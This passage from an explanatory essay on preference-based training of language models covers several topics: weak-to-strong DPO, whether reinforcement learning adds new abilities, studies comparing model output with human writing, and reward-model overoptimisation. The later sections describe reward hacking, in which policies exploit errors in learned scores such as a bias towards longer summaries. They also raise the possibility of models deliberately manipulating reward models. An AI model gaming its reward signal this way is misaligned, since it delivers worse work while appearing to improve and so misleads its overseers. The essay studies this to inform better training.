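The best result slightly exceeds the 63.0 that Tülu reached with its original preference data, for which GPT-4o had rated answers from much stronger models. But Qwen 3B was marginally better than Tülu on average, so the other two rows are the better test. Even a model with a lower average can be stronger on particular tasks. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Qwen 1.5B scored 41.6 against Tülu's 31.2, so Tülu's rise to 39.9 may come partly from imitating better answers. That explanation is less likely for GSM8K, where Tülu began almost ten points ahead of Qwen 1.5B and still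 improved.

In a separate experiment, supervised fine-tuning on weak answers made a model worse. Geng and colleagues took a public preference dataset and removed answers from models near or above the level of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Fine-tuning the larger Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the remaining chosen answers lowered its average over eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1. Training it on the pairs with DPO instead raised the average from 63.9 to 64.5.

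The researchers prove a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, a simple classifier that learns one direction in a space of many dimensions. Each teacher's direction is partly right and partly wrong. Subtracting the weaker teacher's direction from the stronger one's leaves a direction that is still partly right, because the correct part of the stronger teacher's direction is larger. The teachers' errors remain, but in a space with thousands of dimensions they are usually almost unrelated to the student's errors and seldom make them worse. For example, if a student has 80% accuracy and its teachers have 70% and 60%, then with more than 2,000 dimensions at least 90% of such pairs of teachers can improve the student, provided training stops before the teachers' errors build up.

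With language models, however, some gaps in quality between the chosen and rejected answers did not help. When the chosen answers came from Qwen's 72B model and the rejected ones from its 32B or 14B model, training made Tülu worse. Both answers were far better than Tülu's own, and DPO lowered the probability of both, so the researchers suspect that Tülu learned to avoid good behaviour. Gains also levelled off once the gap reached about 0.55 on a five-point quality scale.

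If human choices worked as well as model size did here, people could improve a stronger model by ranking answers at their own level, which they can judge more reliably. Geng's team suggests this could train models beyond human ability but did not try it. Tülu had already trained on about a million examples, most of them from stronger models, and the weak pairs may have brought out skills it had learned then.

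### New abilities, or old ones made reliable?

*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) separates two effects of reinforcement learning. Training expands a model's capability if the trained model can solve at least one problem that the base model would never solve, however often it tried, and improves efficiency if both models can solve a problem but the trained one succeeds more often on its first attempt. Researchers usually study the difference with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

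The most extensive evidence that training mainly improves efficiency comes from Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They studied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check replaces the learned score. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the base models overtook them on every mathematics benchmark. On one of these, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. Among the hardest GSM8K problems that the base model got right, it produced at least one sound line of reasoning for 24 out of 25.

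*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar result for 29 problems that a small mathematics model got wrong before training and right afterwards. Before training, the model had a 23.5% chance of solving these problems on a single random attempt, and it solved all 29 within 64 attempts. The paper does not rule out modest real gains from much longer training.

Other experiments have produced solutions that the base model did not find. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a model with 4 billion parameters failed every puzzle in a family of programming puzzles, with 128 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning in stages, it solved all of them. A model with a 1% chance of solving a puzzle would fail 128 times in a row about 28% of the time, but failing on a whole family is much stronger evidence that the model had no practical chance of finding the solutions.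 *KARL* (2026) trained a model to work as an agent, which takes many steps instead of writing a single reply. After three rounds of training, its best result in two attempts beat the base model's best in sixteen. But sixteen attempts is a small number, because Yue's base models sometimes needed hundreds to catch up.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as new. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training on simpler sub-tasks lets a model build complex chains of reasoning that the base model lacked. If a solution takes ten steps and a model gets each right half the time, it completes all ten about once in a thousand attempts. At 90% per step, it succeeds 35% of the time. This improvement could be described as a new ability or as ten existing abilities made reliable. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that the answer depends on what the base model can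 already do, and finds that in small models, reinforcement learning can fail to find the right combination of steps even when the model has mastered each one. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) accepts that reinforcement learning can help create abilities, but only when rewards are combined with search, interaction or new information.

On balance, published results suggest, though not conclusively, that training mostly helps a model find answers it could already reach more efficiently. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), a survey, finds that about two-thirds of the mathematics and coding studies it cites mainly emphasise better first attempts, while about a third report that the model also solves more problems over many attempts.

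A model can exceed human demonstrations without gaining a strictly new ability. Its pretraining data includes work by far more writers than any team of annotators, and some of those writers are much better than the annotators. A model might, for example, write a poem better than any annotator's once in fifty attempts. Training it to do so most of the time would only reduce the number of attempts it needs, but its typical poem would then be better than the demonstrations.

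Most of these experiments used automatic checks, and the results may not carry over to human comparisons. A pass-or-fail check gives no guidance when every attempt fails, but a judge can still say which of two failures came closer. Geng and colleagues cite earlier work in which models improved by training on pairs of wrong answers, one less wrong than the other. Human comparisons could therefore guide a model towards solutions it almost never reaches by itself, if judges can recognise partial progress. Testing this as thoroughly as Yue's team tested automatic checks would be expensive, because people would have to judge 128,000 answers for each model (256 attempts at each of 500 problems).

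## Has training on comparisons produced work that people prefer to human work?

Judges can reward partial progress even on tasks that nobody knows how to demonstrate. Christiano and colleagues tested this by training Hopper, a simulated robot with one leg, to do backflips. They gave it no example to copy, and it was unclear how to write a formula that would reward a backflip. They watched pairs of short clips and picked the better one 900 times, which took less than an hour. Hopper learned to flip, land upright and flip again. After 800 choices, the robot Half-Cheetah learned to move forward while standing on one leg. After about 1,300, an AI player in the driving game Enduro learned to keep level with the other cars, although changes in the background confused it.

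The researchers made these choices themselves, and the evidence of success is a set of videos. For a more objective test, they took eight standard robotics tasks that already had a reward formula and hid it from the learner. With 700 human comparisons per task, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the formula. With 1,400 comparisons from a program that always picked the clip that scored higher on the formula, the robots did slightly better than those trained on the formula. The team suggests that the learned reward also gave credit for behaviour that usually comes before a reward, so the robots got useful guidance sooner.

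Results on seven Atari games were mixed, even with 5,500 human comparisons for each. In Qbert, the AI player never got past the first level, possibly because one- or two-second clips of that game are confusing to judge. In Enduro, training on human choices worked better than training on the game's own score with a comparable learning algorithm. A player who moves at random rarely scores in Enduro because it rarely overtakes another car, but the judges rewarded any progress towards overtaking. Five thousand choices took about five hours, which would cost about $36 at the American minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computing.

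These experiments don't show that people prefer the result to human work, because the team compared its players with ones trained by other methods, not with human players. Two well-known studies of images and music have the same limit. *Diffusion Model Alignment Using Direct Preference Optimization* (Wallace et al., 2023) trained an image generator on 851,000 pairwise preferences, and *MusicRL* (Cideron et al., 2024) trained a music generator on 300,000 collected from its users. In both studies, people preferred the new model's output to the original model's, but neither study compared it with the work of artists or musicians.

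### Summaries that beat the posters' own

Many Reddit users end a long post with their own short summary, which allows a direct comparison between people's summaries and a model's. Stiennon and colleagues asked annotators to choose between the two. A model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on comparisons, won 61% of the time. A model ten times larger, trained only to imitate the posters' summaries, won 43% of the time. If preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, people would prefer the small model's summaries to the large one's about 67% of the time.

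The posters were ordinary users writing for their own purposes, though, so their summaries were not hard to beat. When annotators scored summaries out of seven, only 23% of the posters' summaries got full marks for overall quality. A 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on comparisons got full marks 45% of the time, compared with 20% for a model of the same size trained only on imitation.

One example shows what the annotators may have disliked. A young man asks in a post for tips on his first ever date, although he once had a girlfriend for three years. In his own summary, he calls it a first date after three years in a relationship, which would puzzle anyone who had not read the post. The larger model's summary describes it as his first ever date and includes the pair's plan to cycle to the beach and his question about what to do and bring.

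The model also had an advantage over the posters. The researchers defined a good summary as one that conveys the post faithfully to someone who can read nothing else, and trained the annotators to apply that definition. The model learned from those annotators' choices. The posters had never seen the instructions, so they may have lost some comparisons because they had a different idea of what a summary is for.

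Length is another possible explanation, since a longer summary can cover more of the post. The team used only posts whose human summaries were between 24 and 48 tokens long, but the model learned to write close to the upper limit. To correct for this, the researchers fitted a formula to their comparisons that takes account of both where each summary came from and how long it is. In the notation of the Bradley-Terry model, it amounts to

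P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(quality gap + c × log(length of A / length of B))

The quality gap depends on which two sources wrote the summaries, and c measures how strongly annotators favour longer summaries. When the lengths are equal, the second term is zero. Suppose a model's summaries are 20% longer than the human ones and win 70% of comparisons, which corresponds to a total of 0.85 inside the brackets. If c is 1.25, length accounts for 1.25 × log(1.2), or about 0.23. The remaining 0.62 is the quality gap, which corresponds to a win rate of 65% at equal lengths.

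The length and the value of c in this example are invented, but the real correction was about as large. It lowered win rates by about 5 percentage points, leaving the 6.7-billion-parameter model at about 65%. Length explained about a third of that model's lead over the imitation model of the same size. The correction may be too large, because annotators can prefer a longer summary for good reasons, such as a detail the shorter one leaves out.

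Training on comparisons clearly worked better than imitating the posters, but it is less clear that it would work better than imitating better writers. Stiennon's team used thousands of hours of annotators' time to collect judgements. For a fair comparison, the same people would have spent similar hours writing careful summaries for a model to imitate. The researchers acknowledge this and say it would have been too expensive.

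### Beating human examples by imitation alone

A model can also beat the human texts it learned from without any comparisons. Stiennon and colleagues found this when they tested their Reddit models on news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*. The reference summaries in this case were the "highlights" that the news sites had published with each article. Annotators again scored overall quality out of seven:

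| Source of the summary | Average length in characters | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| 6.7-billion model, imitation of Reddit summaries | 127 | 4.41 |
| 6.7-billion model, comparisons of Reddit summaries | 175 | 5.25 |
| 6.7-billion model, imitation of news highlights | 300 | 5.40 |
| Human-written highlights | 314 | 5.54 |
| T5, imitation of news highlights | 316 | 5.92 |
| First three sentences of the article | 475 | 6.23 |

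Training on comparisons also helped with summarising news. The Reddit model trained this way nearly matched a model trained on human-written news highlights, although it had never been trained to summarise news and wrote much shorter summaries. But it did not beat the human highlights, while T5, an openly released model trained only to imitate those highlights, beat them with summaries of almost the same length.

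This is possible because a model doesn't have to reproduce all the variation in its examples. Suppose that 30% of writers leave out a key fact. A model that sampled words according to the probabilities it had learned would also leave it out about 30% of the time, but a model that always took the most common choice would include it every time. It would be more reliable than the average writer without knowing anything the writers didn't. T5 also copied extensively from the articles, which helps with accuracy.

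The first three sentences of each article did better still, which suggests that the human highlights were poor summaries. These opening sentences remained slightly ahead after a correction for length (5.68 against 5.54). To see whether their annotators had made a mistake, the researchers checked the 20 cases out of 143 in which the annotators had most strongly preferred the opening sentences, and they mostly agreed with the annotators. In 13 of the 20, the highlights left out a key point, often because the editor had assumed that readers could see the headline. In 10, the highlights included information that was not in the article.

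So a win over human reference texts does not by itself show that training on comparisons made the difference, or even that the winner is good. The Reddit result is stronger evidence, because the imitation models in that test also wrote their most probable text instead of sampling at random, and they still lost to the posters more often than they won.

### Answers compared with those of the model's own teachers

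A stricter test would compare the model with people who did the same task, with the same tools and instructions, as the people whose work it had imitated. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) came close to this in *WebGPT*. They trained GPT-3 to answer questions from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The model typed commands into a text-only web browser to search, follow a link, find a phrase or quote a passage. It then wrote an answer of about a paragraph and cited the quoted passages.

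People first used the same browser to answer questions, and the team fine-tuned the model on about 6,000 of these demonstrations. Judges then compared pairs of the models' answers, and the team trained a reward model on about 16,000 of their choices. For each question, the best version of the system wrote 64 answers, doing separate web research for each, and chose the one the reward model scored highest.

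Judges preferred the system's answer to a demonstrator's 56% of the time, with ties counting as half a win. Both sides cited references, wrote in a similar style and worked to similar criteria, so this comparison is much fairer than the one with Reddit posters. The references also let judges check claims against the quoted passages instead of doing their own research.

Nakano and colleagues took the result as a sign that human feedback was essential, because they would not expect a model that imitates its opponents to beat them more than half the time. They added that an imitator might still do so by being less erratic, as T5 did with the news highlights. Another of their results makes this unlikely here. Judges preferred the best-of-64 answers to those of the model trained only on demonstrations 68% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that figure and the 56% win rate against the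 demonstrators imply that the imitation model would beat the demonstrators only about 37% of the time, so the comparisons would account for the whole winning margin.

A lot of extra work by the model helped produce this result. A demonstrator wrote one answer to each question, while the system wrote 64 and relied on the reward model to pick the best. When the team used the same reward model for reinforcement learning instead, judges preferred the resulting model to the imitation model only 58% of the time. Choosing from 64 answers may have worked better partly because the web is unpredictable, and the extra attempts let the system visit many more sites before choosing the most successful search.

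Judges also preferred the best-of-64 answers to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. The researchers gave this larger win less weight. They had removed the references from the model's answers and hired new judges with only brief instructions, which made the test more like ordinary use but made it harder for the judges to check facts. Many questions on the forum also receive only a few low-effort answers, and the people who ask them want an original explanation rather than a summary of web pages.

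Although people preferred the system's answers to these questions, it did worse than people on TruthfulQA, a set of short questions designed to draw out common misconceptions. It did better than GPT-3, with 75% of its answers true and 54% both true and informative.

The InstructGPT results, which did most to popularise the method, come from comparing models with other models. Ouyang and colleagues found that their annotators preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3, which is the same size, 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of good behaviour. Annotators even preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion. But GPT-3 is only a pretrained model, so a large win over it doesn't show how InstructGPT's answers compare with a person's.

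A more useful figure is InstructGPT's win rate of about 73% over a model trained only on demonstrations by the team's annotators. Unlike Stiennon's posters, these annotators wrote their examples for training, so the figure suggests that comparisons can add something even when the demonstrations suit the task. People who had supplied no training data also preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3, at about the same rate as the original annotators, so the model had not merely learned the tastes of the people who trained it. However, training on comparisons required extra human work, and the team did not test what putting the same amount of work into more demonstrations would have achieved.

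### Competing with trained writers

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) compared AI with much stronger writers than Reddit posters or hired demonstrators. They recruited 28 writers from leading American programmes for the Master of Fine Arts (MFA), the highest degree in creative writing. Each wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of well-known authors, from a list of 50 that included Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood. The writers earned $75 a passage and had no time limit.

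GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions as the writers, including 20 extracts from the author's work, a description of the author's style and a detailed account of what the passage should contain. Readers saw one human passage and one AI passage, unlabeled and in random order. They chose the better-written one or, in a separate task, the one closer to the author's style. The expert readers were the 28 writers, who never judged their own work. The general readers were 516 people with college degrees.

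Chakrabarty and colleagues give their results as odds ratios, which are easy to misread. For the experts' judgements of quality, the ratio was 0.13, but this does not mean that they chose the AI passage 13% of the time. The ratio divides the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human one. Since the second is the first turned upside down, the result is the square of the ordinary odds. The square root of 0.13 is 0.36, and odds of 0.36 to 1 are equivalent to choosing the AI passage about 27% of the time. The same conversion gives the first column of figures below, and the second column comes from a later stage of the study:

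| Readers and question | Chose AI passage, prompted model | Chose AI passage, model fine-tuned on the author's books |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, better written | 27% | 58% |
| Experts, closer to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
| General readers, better written | 57% | 70% |
| General readers, closer to the author's style | 51% | 80% |

When the AI was only prompted, experts clearly preferred the human passages. General readers slightly preferred the AI's, although they barely agreed with one another. Chakrabarty and colleagues also cite a *New York Times* quiz from 2026 in which more than 86,000 readers compared human and AI passages, and 54% preferred the AI's. People who choose to take a newspaper quiz are not a representative sample, but the figure is close to that for the general readers.

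In the study by Patwardhan and colleagues, experts in other fields also preferred the human professional's work to GPT-5's in most comparisons. The three models compared with the MFA writers date from 2024, and the experts who judged them might judge a current model differently.

Either group could supply the comparisons for training, but their choices would push a model in opposite directions. A reward model that fitted the general readers' choices would score the prompted models' prose about 0.3 higher than the MFA writers' prose, while one that fitted the experts' choices would score it about 1.0 lower.

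### What the authors' books changed

In the second stage, Chakrabarty and colleagues bought the complete works of 30 living authors and divided them into extracts of 250 to 650 words. GPT-4o wrote a description of what happened in each extract. The team then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o for each author to turn the descriptions back into the author's own text. They left the extracts on which the MFA writers had based their passages out of the training data, so that the models could not repeat them.

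This reversed the experts' verdict. They now chose the AI passage as better written 58% of the time and as closer to the author's style 74% of the time. The quality result is less certain. Its 95% confidence interval is about 52% to 63%, so the experts' preference on quality may have been very slight. General readers preferred the AI passages by a wider margin on both questions.

The result also varied between authors. With both groups of readers combined, the fine-tuned model won more than half the quality comparisons for 28 of the 30 authors, and its lead was statistically significant for 21 authors. These counts mostly reflect the general readers' judgments, because 21 general readers and only three experts judged each pair. Training the model on more of an author's text made almost no difference.

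The new training used demonstrations and no comparisons, so the study challenges the claim that models surpass human writers because they are trained on people's choices. Earlier preference training may have contributed, since GPT-4o was already a finished chat model. But the same model lost clearly to the MFA writers before it was trained on the authors' books, so the books must account for the change.

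This result is consistent with the argument that imitation is limited by the skill of the people imitated. Celebrated novelists wrote the training texts, while the human competitors were talented students and recent graduates. A good imitation of Margaret Atwood can beat an MFA student's imitation without being as good as her own work. Chakrabarty and colleagues did not ask readers whether they preferred the models' passages to the novelists' originals, so the study did not test whether the models had surpassed the writers they imitated.

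Fine-tuning seems to have worked partly by removing habits that the experts disliked. Pangram, a program for detecting AI text, identified 97% of the prompted passages as machine-written but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. The experts tended to like prompted passages less when Pangram rated them as more likely to be AI text, and the number of clichés explained about 16% of this effect. After fine-tuning, clichés explained almost none of it. General readers had not minded the detectable passages.

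Preference training may be one source of these habits. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on the Quality and Detectability* (Xu and Zubiaga, 2025) compared versions of Llama-7B, a small model from Meta, before and after RLHF. The training made the answers better, more detailed and better structured, but also longer, more repetitive, less varied and easier to detect as machine-written. However, the study covers question answering and instructions, not fiction, and some of the preferences came from language models instead of people. It shows that preference training can produce a recognisable style, but not that it produced the style the MFA readers disliked.

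The experiment would have been more informative about training on comparisons if it had included a third group of models, trained on the MFA readers' choices instead of on books. Readers could then have compared writing from models trained each way with the same human passages. The MFA readers explained each choice in two or three sentences, but the researchers used the choices to evaluate the models, not to train them.

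### Training on experts' preferences

Another study from the same year, *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025), did train a model on experts' preferences about prose. Professional writers had improved 1,282 AI-written paragraphs, making about eight edits to each, and the researchers treated every edited paragraph as preferred to its original. This reduces the risk of choosing between two bad answers, but it requires more skill from the expert, who has to write the better version.

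The team trained a reward model on 1,000 of these pairs, along with scores that the experts had given. They separately fine-tuned language models to imitate the editors by finding weak phrases, rewriting them and putting the changes into the text. For each of 100 new drafts, the system then produced 20 edited versions and the reward model chose the best. Nine professional writers ranked three texts for each draft without help from the reward model:

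| Text | Average rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|
| First draft | 2.26 |
| Edited version chosen at random | 2.09 |
| Edited version chosen by the reward model | 1.58 |

Imitating the editors improved the average rank by 0.17. Using the reward model to choose among the edits improved it by a further 0.51, about three times as much, but required 20 attempts. The experts agreed with the reward model's choice in 66% of comparisons, and in 72% when the scores differed by more than one point on a ten-point scale.

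All three texts in each set came from AI models, so the rankings show that expert preferences can improve machine writing, but not whether the result matches human writing. The researchers used the reward model's scores to compare the two. The best AI models had median scores of about 7.0 when given detailed instructions about content, while passages by MFA students had a median of 8.6. The researchers conclude that their edited text is "no where near expert quality writing".

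The scores are weak evidence for that, though it may be true. Before making this comparison, the team had added 180 passages by human writers to the reward model's training data. They gave every passage by an award-winning author the maximum score of 10 and every published passage by an MFA student 7.5. The reward model could therefore have learned to give high scores to anything that looked human. Even before this change, it agreed with the labels on almost every pair in a test set of human and AI texts. So did Pangram, which is designed to tell human text from AI text and doesn't measure quality.

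An ordinary language model would not have solved the problem as a judge. GPT-4o nearly always preferred the AI's text, so it agreed with the labels on the same test set only 7.5% of the time. The researchers could have concluded that human writers were much better or much worse than the AI, depending on which automatic judge they trusted.

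## What happens when a model is pushed too hard towards the learned score?

A reward model can match human judgments on a fixed set of texts and still be a poor target for training. Stiennon and colleagues tested their larger reward model on summaries of news articles, which it had not been trained on. Its choices matched those of annotators 66.5% of the time, almost as often as annotators agreed with each other (66.9%). But it was biased towards longer summaries. When annotators made small edits that improved a summary and also shortened it, people preferred the edited version 76% of the time, while the reward model scored it higher only 63% of the time.

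The learned score's bias towards longer summaries lowers its accuracy by a few points on a fixed test. But during training, a policy can raise its score by writing longer summaries whether or not they are better, so the same bias can affect everything the policy writes.

### Why a search for high scores finds the errors

A reward model's score is the true quality of an answer plus an error. Among randomly chosen answers, the errors are too high about as often as too low. Among the highest-scoring answers they are mostly too high, because a positive error helps an answer reach the top. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the size of this effect for the case where quality and error are independent and both follow bell curves. With everything measured from its average,

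expected quality = score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

Var is the variance, a measure of spread. If the errors have half the variance of quality, the fraction is 2/3, so an answer that scores 3 points above the mean is, on average, only 2 points better than the mean.

This effect makes training disappointing but not harmful, because a higher score still means a better answer. Real policies do get worse, so Gao and colleagues look for a second cause, which they expect to find in unfamiliar text. Suppose the longer answer was more informative in every pair that annotators saw. The reward model may learn that longer answers are better, which is true of those pairs, but it has no evidence about answers five times as long. Training on the score will lead the policy to write such answers, which the original policy hardly ever did. Both effects are examples of Goodhart's law, the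 adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

### The decline that human judges saw

Stiennon's team tested this by training a series of policies on an early version of their reward model. They varied the KL penalty so that some policies stayed near the starting model and others moved far from it. Annotators then compared each policy's summaries with the ones the Reddit posters had written.

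Light training improved the summaries. With heavier training, people preferred the policies' summaries less often than the reward model predicted, and eventually its higher scores tended to go to summaries people liked less. The team also used best-of-n to maximise ROUGE, an automatic score based on words shared with a human summary. Quality peaked sooner and much lower than it did with the learned reward models.

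### A curve for the rise and fall

Tracing this curve precisely takes more human judgements than most projects can afford. Gao and colleagues replaced the people with a "gold" reward model, whose scores they treated as the truth. This model, a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project, labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. They trained much smaller reward models on 90,000 of these pairs, optimised a policy against a small model's score, and checked the results with the gold model.

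One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 answers, a small reward model scored "A sponge" highest. Among 100, it scored a sentence about a tornado highest. The small model's score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34.

Single prompts are erratic, but averages over many prompts followed simple formulas. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. The gold score, measured from the starting policy's average, is then

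best-of-n: d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × log d)

The numbers a and b come from fitting the curves, and they differ between the two methods and between reward models. Roughly, a is the rate of improvement at the start, and b determines how soon errors in the score outweigh that improvement. For best-of-n, the peak is at d = a/(2b), with height a²/(4b). For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1).

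The divergence for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, so it is easy to work out an example. With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.25, the formula gives:

| Answers sampled | KL divergence | d | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 148 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The unit is one standard deviation of the gold scores. In this example, sampling beyond the first 148 answers makes the result worse. Gao's team chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, then tested it at n = 60,000, where its prediction held. This is better evidence for the formula than a close fit to data already collected.

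Reinforcement learning moves much further from the starting model than best-of-n does for the same improvement. Best-of-n always samples from the original policy, whereas each step of reinforcement learning begins where the last one ended. One of Stiennon's policies had a divergence of 250, compared with 10 for choosing the best of 60,000 answers. A safe distance for one method is therefore a poor guide to the safe distance for the other.

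The gold model is only another reward model. It scored the answer chosen from 30,000, which was about a pothole, at 0.55 and "A sponge" at only 0.48. The curves measure how far a small reward model's scores depart from a larger one's, and don't account for cases where human judges prefer the worse answer. Gao and colleagues warn that their policies were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that the formulas may not hold for models that can.

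### Larger reward models and more comparisons

In Gao's experiments, larger reward models gave higher peaks. For reinforcement learning, the same value of a fitted reward models of every size, while b fell smoothly as size increased. The researchers interpreted this as larger reward models coping better with unfamiliar text. Using a larger policy made little difference to the decline. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance, although the larger one started out better and had less to gain.

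More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size did only slightly better than chance. Repeating the same data barely helped. A reward model that guesses has a loss of 0.693. The loss was 0.686 after one pass over 2,000 comparisons, 0.684 after four passes, and 0.655 after one pass over 8,000 different comparisons. Stiennon and colleagues, using human labels, found that doubling the number of comparisons made the reward model about 1.1 percentage points more accurate, while doubling its size added about 1.8 points.

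Gao's team found no tidy formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the policy may use, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K))

In this argument, the quality of each possible answer is a random draw from a bell curve. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and in this simplified model they give no information about any others. The policy can therefore do no better than pick the best of those 2M. The best of N draws from a bell curve is at most about √(2 log N) standard deviations above average, a limit that grows very slowly with N. If all the comparisons were relevant to every prompt, 600 of them would limit the gain to about 3.8 standard deviations and 300,000 would limit it to about 5.2. Separately, a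 policy with a divergence of K can gain at most √(2K) standard deviations, however good its data.

Aouad and colleagues tested how the number of comparisons, M, affects the highest gold score that best-of-n reaches, with n up to 8,192. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest reward model, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak score, log M explained 99.0%, and a straight line in M explained 57%, so the results for that model barely distinguish the first two. For the two larger reward models, the square root of log M fit significantly better than log M. The peak still grew slowly with M when random noise reversed about a third of the labels.

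The result suggests how far to optimise for a given amount of data, because divergence beyond log M adds more risk than improvement. Ten times as many comparisons would justify only about 2.3 more units of divergence. The rule is still theoretical for human feedback, since the tests used neither human labels nor a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

### Does DPO avoid the problem?

DPO has no separate reward model for the policy to exploit, but its results rise and fall in much the same way. For *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues trained models of three sizes on the Reddit comparisons, using DPO and two relatives, IPO and SLiC, which apply different loss functions to the same pairs. For each combination, they tried seven settings of the penalty weight β and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries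 with those the posters wrote.

With all three methods, the win rate rose as the model moved away from the reference model, then fell beyond a certain distance. With a weak penalty, most runs of the largest model did best after training on only a quarter of the data. The smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, declined almost at once. IPO was the least affected, and with the 6.9-billion-parameter model it showed little or no decline. Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, but a simple quadratic in d fitted them about equally well, so the exact shape of the curve is uncertain.

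The cause must be somewhat different from the one in RLHF. Rafailov's team illustrate their explanation with three possible answers, A, B and C. Suppose that one judge prefers A to B, another prefers B to A, and nobody has compared either with C. If the reference model gives A and B equal probability, the DPO loss is lowest whenever the policy does too. A policy that writes each of them half the time meets that condition, but so does one that almost always writes C and splits the remaining probability equally between A and B. Real datasets cover a tiny fraction of possible answers, so a policy can fit the pairs well while shifting probability to text that nobody has judged.

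Training statistics are a poor guide to whether quality has started to fall. For DPO and SLiC, the policy's win rate had little relation to its loss or to how accurately it ranked pairs, so developers have to judge new output to find out.

Later work mostly confirms the pattern but disagrees about how severe it is. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, finds it in RLHF, DPO and the selection of answers after training. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) argues that DPO's version is a different problem, closer to overfitting the recorded pairs. DPO beat PPO in its experiments, but the PPO run was badly over-optimised, so the result shows only that DPO can be the safer choice when reinforcement learning goes wrong.

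One remedy designed for DPO is importance sampling, which reweights the recorded pairs to correct for the difference between the policy that generated them and the current one. In *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025), summaries from the best setting beat the dataset's preferred summaries in about 92% of comparisons judged by a gold reward model. That setting also moved the policy further from the reference model than the other settings did.

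### How well the remedies work

The usual safeguard is the KL penalty. In Gao's experiments, it stopped the policy from moving too far, but a policy trained with the penalty had the same gold score as one trained without it and stopped at the same distance. The penalty did raise the small reward model's score at that distance, which widened the gap between apparent and true quality. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

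Early stopping is therefore about as good as the penalty in that setting, and it takes less compute. But it is hard to know when to stop, because the learned score keeps rising after quality has begun to fall. Some researchers have tried penalties other than KL divergence. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes one based on chi-squared divergence, which restrains the policy more strongly and reduces over-optimisation.

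Fresh comparisons attack the cause, and Gao's formula gives a rough estimate of how much they help. If the policy covers the same total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, its final true score rises by

b × d × log k

Going from one round to three adds 1.10 × b × d, and going from three to six adds another 0.69 × b × d. This estimate assumes that a and b stay the same from round to round and that the distances add up. Fresh comparisons don't reduce the part of the shortfall caused by random errors in the scores, which the formula counts in a.

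*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated rounds of RLHF using a gold reward model. Over-optimisation shrank with each round but never disappeared, and the improvement began to level off after three rounds. Restarting each round from the original policy was the most reliable approach, although it limited how far the policy could improve. In Ziegler's 2019 study, human judges also favoured the summariser trained with fresh comparisons.

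An ensemble, a group of reward models trained separately, can expose doubtful scores. If four models score an answer at 2 and a fifth scores it at −1, using the lowest score or subtracting a penalty for disagreement reduces the policy's reward for that answer. Neither method corrects an error that all the models share. If every model has learned from the same pairs that longer is better, they will all score an overlong answer too highly. Aouad and colleagues cite studies in which ensembles reduced over-optimisation, including one by Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) whose title states that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

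### Predictable writing and a recognisable style

A model's answers can also become less varied without the model passing the peak of the curve. Each answer may be good on its own, but the answers may still resemble each other or share a style that readers recognise.

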